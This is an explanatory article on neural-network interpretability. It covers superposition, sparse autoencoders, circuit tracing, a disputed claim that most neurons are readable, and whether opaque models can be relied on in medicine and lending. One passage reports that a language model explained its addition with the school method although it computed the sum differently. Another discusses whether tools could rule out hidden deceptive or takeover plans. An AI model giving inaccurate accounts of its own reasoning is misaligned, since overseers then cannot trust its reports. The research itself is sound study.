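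The output falsely indicates that B is present and misses both A and C. A different bias would not help, because the point on the plane is exactly where it would be if B alone were active with a strength of 0.62. When two neighbouring features are active, such as A and B, the network detects both and nothing else. But five of the ten possible pairs are not neighbours, and each of these produces a false signal for the feature between them.

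Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each of the five features is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in 81 per cent of cases. If each is active 10 per cent of the time, this falls to 8 per cent, and at 1 per cent it happens about once in 1,000 cases. Elhage and colleagues assume that many features of the real world are sparse. Most parts of a photograph do not contain a dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

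A formula for the error of a purely linear network shows the trade-off that training has to make:

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, Wᵢ is its direction, and the length |Wᵢ| is close to 1 if the network represents the feature fully and 0 if the feature is left out. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum, taken over pairs of different features, rises as their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Replacing negative results with zero changes this, because negative overlap then causes no error as long as only one feature is active, which makes opposite directions useful for storing extra features.

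In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons, with less interference between any two of them than when five features are arranged as a pentagon in a plane.

Reading the network one hidden value at a time is confusing. In the pentagon, the first hidden value is the point's horizontal position, which is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. It responds to all five features, although they are distinct. A reader needs to look at directions instead, but the hidden values do not show which directions matter or how many there are.

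Polysemantic neurons, which encode several features each, do not prove that a network uses superposition. If two features have directions at 45° and 135° on a plane, each hidden value responds to both, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) draws the same distinction and describes superposition as compression beyond the point at which the network can store everything without loss.

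In the toy experiments, the researchers knew the features because they had created them, so toy networks are useful for testing new methods of taking networks apart, as in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Nobody has a list of the features in a real model, and even what counts as a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They also thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. The hypothesis itself was challenged in 2026.

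### Concepts that people lack

Even if researchers find the right directions, some may stand for properties that nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues mention that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that people would not initially understand. Networks can also use unfamiliar methods for much simpler tasks. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary, but the network used Fourier transforms, which express things as combinations of waves. Researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

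Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because programs play it far better than people do and human players have recorded their ideas about it for centuries. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, had more mixed results with a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may encode concepts unfamiliar to people, or they may encode the familiar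 ones in a form that is harder to detect.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then to teach them to grandmasters. They compared the network's activity on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, it varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack, although not every extra direction is necessarily a useful concept.

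To find particular concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with an inferior line that it had considered. They looked for a list of numbers v such that

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(inferior)

at every step, where z is the network's internal activity and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. They also kept v as sparse as they could. Such a v represents something that the chosen line has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero was avoiding.

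This method produced many candidate concepts, some of them already familiar to chess players or relevant to only one position. The researchers kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned them, which removed 97.6 per cent. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation unaided. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without a verbal explanation or a name for the concept. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct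 if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed, though the detour looks like a waste of time. With the king exposed, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and still have the better position.

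Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence that the players learned the particular concepts. Only four players took part, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, although the researchers think that top players do this anyway. The researchers also favoured concepts that another network could learn, so the results provide little evidence about the ones they discarded.

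No one ended up with a full explanation either. The researchers described one concept as roughly improving the placement of pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admitted that it was unclear exactly what its examples had in common. The grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers could define. That would help them win games, but a similar skill would not let a bank employee explain a refusal to an applicant.

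### Effort and limits in principle

With enough effort, researchers can mostly overcome a network's size and lack of a design. Computers can read billions of weights, and researchers have recovered methods that nobody designed, including the one for clock arithmetic. In small networks, a computer can also work out the interactions by trying every combination. The network that Méloux and colleagues trained has 18 connections, which form 262,144 possible subsets. With 100 connections, however, a computer checking a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years.

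Researchers who study larger networks have to use shortcuts, which may miss the best explanation. Whether better shortcuts exist is partly a mathematical question. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational difficulty of finding circuits, which they think suggests that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits. Such results usually concern the hardest possible cases, though, and finding circuits in trained networks may be easier.

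One network can have many rival explanations, which might be a limit in principle if several of them pass even the strictest reasonable tests. Interference is less of an obstacle than it seems. When A and C together put the pentagon network at the same point as B alone, no method can distinguish the two situations from that point. But the network's later steps also process both situations the same way, so we can accurately say that the network treats them alike without leaving out anything about how it works.

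People's ability to grasp unfamiliar concepts, rather than the network itself, could limit what can be explained. The chess study gives some hope, but chess is unusually well suited to teaching. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an article which points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to colleagues. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will produce solutions physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He considers this unacceptable but not inevitable, because new tools, perhaps also based on AI, might break such solutions into pieces that people can follow.

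## How much of a network researchers can now read

As of late 2026, researchers can label many parts of a network and explain some of its behaviours, but they cannot show that a large model lacks a dangerous behaviour. These claims differ greatly in strength. In the bank's model, researchers might label a neuron as active for applicants from a certain district, but that would not explain how the model arrived at a refusal. Even explaining a thousand refusals would not prove that the model never infers an applicant's ethnicity, because it might do so for the next applicant.

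### Splitting activity into features

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers need a way to find the directions of features. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. They record the activity of one layer, a list of numbers x, while the model processes a large amount of text. From x, the autoencoder calculates the activity of its own hidden neurons, called latents, keeps the few most active ones and sets the others to zero. It then rebuilds x as well as it can from what is left:

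x̂ = c + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

Here f1 is the activity of latent 1, d1 is that latent's direction, and c is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts the directions and the autoencoder's other weights to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Since only a few latents can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs x most accurately if each direction matches a pattern that recurs in the layer's activity.

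In the pentagon network, for example, the two hidden values are 0.31 and 0.95 when only feature B is active. An autoencoder that had learned the five directions would turn these values into a 1 for one latent and a 0 for the other four. A researcher could then look at the inputs that activate this latent and label it "B".

For a real model, researchers have to choose the number of latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly used 64 latents for each number in x and let 32 be active at a time. For a layer with 4,096 numbers, that makes 262,144 latents, far too many to label by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model the passages that most activate each latent and ask it for a label.

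The method had some early success in 2023 with a model of only 512 neurons, in which researchers found a feature for God. Researchers became less hopeful when they moved on to real language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any text that was faintly religious or awe-inspiring, or that had no logical connection to God.

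For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods like the linear probe. To build a probe, a researcher averages the model's activity over many examples of a concept, such as cats, and treats the result as the concept's direction. A probe can only find concepts that a researcher thinks to look for, whereas an autoencoder could in theory reveal unexpected ones.

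### Labels for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether good labels show that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random copy cannot predict text, so it has no learned features to find. A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder. To test a label, the researchers gave the labeling model passages with certain words marked and asked it whether those words activated the latent.

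In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as the labels for trained ones. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activity of both kinds of network with similar accuracy in many cases. The random networks scored noticeably worse only in the smaller models.

A random network still receives real text, and it turns each word into the same numbers every time the word occurs. An autoencoder can therefore develop a latent that is active on the word "serendipitous", and a language model can label it correctly. When the researchers instead gave each word new random numbers at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance. The researchers suggest that random networks preserve or even amplify patterns in the text, but they leave the exact mechanism open.

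Latents from random networks tended to respond to only one word or a handful of words, however deep the layer. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. The autoencoders had therefore probably found something that training produced, but the usual scores did not measure it. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their analysis on a random network as a control.

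The problem may also be worse for language than for other data. The same paper cites work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Tracing a calculation

Even an accurate label for a feature doesn't show what the model does with it. In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for following features from the prompt to the answer. They first build a replacement model, in which a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the neurons would have computed from the activity it receives, rather than to rebuild that activity. "Cross-layer" means that a feature found in one layer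 can contribute directly to all later layers.

For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows for the contributions between them. They hold some parts of the model fixed, including which earlier words the attention heads draw information from. With these parts fixed, the contributions add up, and each arrow's strength is the sending feature's activity multiplied by the connection's weight. The researchers remove the weak arrows so that a person can read the graph. Because the replacement model only imitates the original, they also need to test the graph on the original, for instance by suppressing a feature there and checking that the answer changes as expected from the graph.

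Anthropic used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed only its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives the correct answer, 95, because it is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This explanation is easy to follow and leads to the right result, but it does not describe how the model found the answer. The model probably learned to explain addition from human writing, but developed its own method separately during training. A bank that asked a language model to explain the model's loan decisions could get an equally plausible and inaccurate account.

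Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among these successes. People can therefore sometimes explain, at least in part, how a commercial language model produced an answer. The other prompts may involve quite different mechanisms, so the successes are not a representative sample of how the model works.

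### The cat and car neuron

Many researchers had concluded that a network's neurons were unreadable, which is why autoencoders and transcoders put something else in their place. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internals of models, and had helped to establish the view he now rejects.

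Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts in InceptionV1, an image model Google developed in 2014. In a 2020 paper, he and his colleagues described the neuron as responding to a mixture of unrelated things. He now thinks it detects V shapes, such as the pointed outline of a cat's face or the front of a car seen at an angle.

A shared shape would not be convincing by itself, because an inventive person can find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and links them as products of Italy. To test whether the neuron responds to Italian products, a researcher would have to try some that were not on the list, as well as shotguns from other countries.

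Cammarata's label makes correct predictions of this kind. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron is also active for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes reduce its activity. Even so, the label may be incomplete. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more strongly than a V-shaped flame does, someone who knows only the label "V shape" will predict its activity badly.

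Cammarata proposes that most other neurons that seem to mix unrelated things result from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect things that resemble what it already detects, then things that resemble those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated.

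Under recursive generalisation, one of a neuron's functions is a clue to the next. Superposition would instead combine things because they rarely occur together, so knowing one function would tell a researcher almost nothing about the others. Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things turn out not to. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, Cammarata found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they were "pr" words too.

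His case against superposition also rests on experiments with image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons made the network combine unrelated features, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts. For example, a small version might have one neuron for all cars instead of several for particular kinds.

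The 2020 paper also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and he knows of no second published example. This weakens the evidence considerably, since storing the feature there serves no purpose if no later neuron reads it.

These findings make superposition a poor explanation for its most famous example, though they depend heavily on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are interpretable. They do not apply to the toy networks, in which researchers could see features sharing hidden values. They also do not show how much superposition there is in language models, for which he relies on a different kind of evidence.

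### Counting readable neurons

That evidence is a count of what he calls poles. In the networks described so far, a neuron's activity is either positive or zero. Many recent language models have neurons whose activity can also be strongly negative. Such a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, passes g through a smooth function and multiplies the result by u:

activity = SiLU(g) · u

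SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU behaves roughly like max(0, g). If g is 3, the neuron's activity is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. Positive and negative activity have opposite effects on later layers, so they can do different jobs. Each sign is a pole, and the essay counts a neuron's two poles separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Counting by pole can make neurons seem simpler than they are, because a neuron that responded to tax law at its positive pole and to birdsong at its negative pole would count as two poles with one job each.

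The figures also depend on how much weak activity the audit includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. If the audit ignores the weak activity, the neuron counts as responding to one subject; otherwise, it counts as responding to one main subject and several related ones. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, looking only at strong activity, the share of poles that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97 per cent. The figures also depend on whether similar idioms in different languages count as one thing.

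Mistakes by the automated tools can push the result the other way. One tool reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated functions, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters for cases like the "iy" neuron, where a series of small steps, each of them natural, can end far from where it began. An engineer who wants to know what the neuron will respond to needs to know every step. Cammarata argues that the exact percentage matters little and that the important question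 is why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but readers will take 90 per cent as a measurement, and two careful researchers could get quite different figures from the same neurons.

Many readers also compared it with a much lower figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier project used a different model, counted whole neurons and applied a different test. Its researchers had a language model explain a neuron and then predict the neuron's activity from that explanation, which they scored by how well the predictions matched. A neuron can have one main function and still fail this test if the explanation is too vague to predict how strongly the neuron will respond.

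| | 2023 project | 2026 check of the same model | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What the researchers counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Test | Explanation predicts activity | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% of 500 | About 90% |

The most useful comparison is with the middle column, whose figures Hindustan Times reported. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. Chance variation in a sample of that size is about 4 percentage points either way. The model is the same, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a more lenient test. Nobody has separated the two effects, but a researcher could do so by applying the 2023 test to the new explanations.

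### What the neurons' activity is for

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and contains more formal tests. Its authors also work at Goodfire and include Cammarata, so it is not an independent check. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

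To find out how much of the activity matters, the researchers ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by how active they were on each token. They kept the most active 7.8 per cent in each layer, set the rest to zero and measured the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

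This result partly answers the complaint that the audit neglects weak activity, because most of that activity evidently contributes little to the average prediction. But an average can hide rare failures, and a dangerous behaviour could easily be as rare as one token in 10,000. If removing the weak activity ruined the model's predictions on that fraction of tokens, adding 10 to the loss each time, the average would rise by only 0.001, or 0.05 per cent of a loss of 2, and nobody would notice.

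The researchers next examined what individual neurons do. For each one, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activity and which later ones used it, then grouped the resulting patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron's main mode, for example, was for Colorado, and it had a rare mode for tornadoes. This approach is stricter than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, and it takes circuits into account. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

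AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron, replacing its strong activity with values predicted from the description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

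Writing such texts is a demanding test, because a label that merely fitted old examples would probably fail it. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because random text is an easy comparison. Almost anyone can tell a passage about Colorado from one about cookery, but telling it from one about Utah would be harder. High accuracy can also produce many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. If the neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are right 95 per cent of the time for both active and inactive passages, then about 50 of the 999 inactive passages will be wrongly flagged, and only about 2 per cent of all flagged passages will be ones where the neuron is active.

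### Larger models use more neurons

The test of weak activity covered only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers did not remove any neurons from its shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. On 28 November, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of active neurons once the shared expert is included. That share is still small, as is the 12 per cent that the model needs to stay within the same rise in loss if all the neurons are ranked together.

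The group then repeated the measurement on 23 openly available models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, they looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose.

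| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than six months without a break to go through them. Despite the post's title, this does not contradict Cammarata's main claim, because every neuron could be readable even if the whole calculation were too long for anyone to read. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons matter, not how many functions each one has. At the end of November, the group was still preparing a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

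The group also questioned whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. Each neuron's strongest activity falls on few different words, but the router has already sorted the words, so each expert receives only a limited selection. In two models, the group sorted the words with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from the sorting. The group did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

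Cammarata is more hopeful about larger models. He argues that their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, and that each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, as solved words do in a crossword. AI agents could also do most of the reading. This might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls that idea highly speculative. The counts from the 23 models show how much such agents would have to combine to explain even one word.

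### Ruling out a behaviour

An OpenAI employee thought that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history", while Nanda, as IBTimes UK reports, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". They may have been judging it by different standards. If most neurons have a main function that people can describe, labelling a network is much easier than researchers believed in 2023. Nanda is more concerned with whether anyone can guarantee a complete description of a network.

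His deliberately absurd example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. "Pointed objects" could correctly describe everything the neuron responds to, and someone who read only the labels would still miss the plan. The neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a harmful combination might involve hundreds of neurons. The tracing in the companion paper partly answers this objection because it includes the neurons that each one works with. However, it still describes the network one neuron at a time, and a plan of this kind would not be contained in any single neuron.

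Cammarata accepts part of this. He expects that whatever contributes to deception in a model has its own detailed structure, which researchers will not find by looking for a single "deception" neuron, so he recommends mapping the whole network before studying deception. But such a map could support a guarantee only if it were nearly complete. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2 to 4 per cent that nobody yet understands would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The map would also have to cover the attention heads, which the count of poles does not include.

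Researchers can prove that a very small network lacks a particular behaviour. For example, anyone can work through the four standard inputs of the counting network and confirm that it never outputs 2. Nobody can do the same for a language model, and autoencoders, attribution graphs and labelled neurons are not substitutes for such a proof.

These tools are better at finding a problem than ruling one out. If a researcher found a neuron in the bank's model that was active for applicants of one ethnicity, and showed that suppressing it changed the decisions, the bank would have to act even if no one had read the rest of the network. If she found no such neuron, the model might still infer ethnicity from a combination of neurons whose individual labels were accurate and harmless.

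## Whether an opaque model may be relied on

Hospitals, banks and courts often have to decide whether to use a model that nobody can fully explain. Critics of such use tend to reason as follows:

1. The model is opaque, so nobody can explain its outputs by reading its weights.
2. In serious matters, such as medical treatment, loans and criminal sentences, people are justified in relying on an output only if they have an explanation of it.
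3. Explanations that a separate method produces after training are not good enough.
4. People should therefore not rely on opaque models in serious matters.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows. The first is true of large networks as of late 2026, because researchers can explain only some of their outputs. The second and third are much less certain.

### Reliability without an explanation

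Medicine depends heavily on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Evidence that such drugs work justifies using them, and a randomised trial can supply it by comparing patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. Patients have sometimes fared worse when doctors relied on a plausible explanation instead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

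In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply similar reasoning to medical AI. They call their view computational reliabilism, after reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, they argue that hospital staff are justified in trusting a program that calculates chemotherapy doses if it reliably produces trustworthy results, whether or not anyone can follow its calculations.

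The staff still need reasons to think the program is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, test whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions, look at how well earlier systems of the same sort have worked, and ask experts to judge the results. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) draws on a wider range of indicators, including formal methods and the research culture in which a system was built. Durán and Jongsma's 2021 paper is not entirely consistent about transparency, since it argues that reliability does not require transparency but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

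AlphaFold 2 has an unusually good record. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of the predictions that scientists have compared with data were highly accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies people in expecting the next prediction to be correct or very nearly so.

A good record is stronger evidence when it is long and when the next case resembles the earlier ones. Suppose the dosing program made no serious errors in 3,000 cases picked at random from the patients it will serve. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have a probability of 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, of doing this well, so the staff can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But if 1 per cent of the patients have a rare kidney disorder, the test included only about 30 of them. Thirty correct doses in a row are compatible with an error rate of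 nearly 10 per cent in that group. The record is also weak evidence of how the program would perform at a hospital with different patients or working methods. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about images of black holes, which astronomers reconstruct from sparse and noisy radio signals. They would trust an opaque model there only if other methods provided independent checks on its results, and they see little need to make the model explainable if those checks exist. Some of the proposed models would learn from simulations of the hot plasma around a black hole, but physicists do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. A model trained on them could learn their errors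 and still pass every test based on the same simulations, so those tests would not be independent checks.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for requiring explanations comes from a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 86 per cent of the time. The figure for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum, was about 77 per cent.

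Another program, which learned readable rules from the data, produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what similar patterns it might also contain. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

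Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, as some invented figures show. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it, while 10 per cent of other patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a risk of 5 per cent matches the records exactly, so it passes any test that uses them. If a hospital then sends these patients home because of their low scores, four times as many will die.

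The case does not prove that reliance requires an explanation, though. The model correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals already gave, but the hospitals wanted to know who could safely do without it. Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and a similar rule for models would have limited this one to predictions it had been tested on. A trial in which the scores decided who went home would probably have revealed the danger too, but perhaps only after some patients had died.

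The readable rule revealed the problem with almost no effort, which is a good practical reason to want explanations. Doctors could recognize the problem because they already knew that asthma was dangerous and could guess why the records suggested otherwise. If the rule had concerned a blood protein that nobody had studied, they might have accepted it as a discovery. Limiting a model to tested uses also requires people to know which differences between cases matter. Wood and Rebera point out that users of an opaque system may not know what could cause it to err, and so cannot restrict its use to avoid the error.

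### Standards for people and machines

People also make serious decisions in ways that nobody can inspect. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant, but no one can check them against what happened in her brain, and she may have thought of them after deciding. In this respect she resembles the language model that explained its addition by the method taught in school.

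Durán and Jongsma cite this argument and add that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them. But the scanner is opaque to the doctor only because she lacks the training. An engineer can explain how it works and predict when it will fail. No engineer can do this for a large network, so the loan officer's brain is a closer comparison.

In a 2022 reply to Zerilli and colleagues, Günther and Kasirzadeh described two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people, and discussed the consequences for automated transport. Some differences between people and models could justify a double standard. A bank's 200 loan officers have different prejudices and blind spots, so an applicant whom one of them treats unfairly may do better with another, whereas a single model makes the same mistake in every branch. People also tend to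 fail in ways that other people can anticipate. Someone who has learned to recognise fish will still recognise one when nobody is holding it, but an image model that had learned to look for anglers' fingers might not.

It is also easier to examine a model than a person. A bank can run the same application through its model thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. An employee could not review that many versions or keep her earlier answers from affecting later ones. It seems reasonable to demand more of machines when they can be examined more closely, but this supports more thorough testing at least as much as it supports a demand for explanations.

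### Reasons to want an explanation anyway

Durán and Jongsma hold that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result without justifying her in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first.

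Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of these arguments are compelling but that there are still reasons for fear. They begin with this gap between belief and action. An explanation of the algorithm would not tell the doctors how to weigh an infection against side effects, but it could sometimes help them. For example, if they learned that the warning depended mainly on the baby's heart rate, they could check whether the sensor had come loose.

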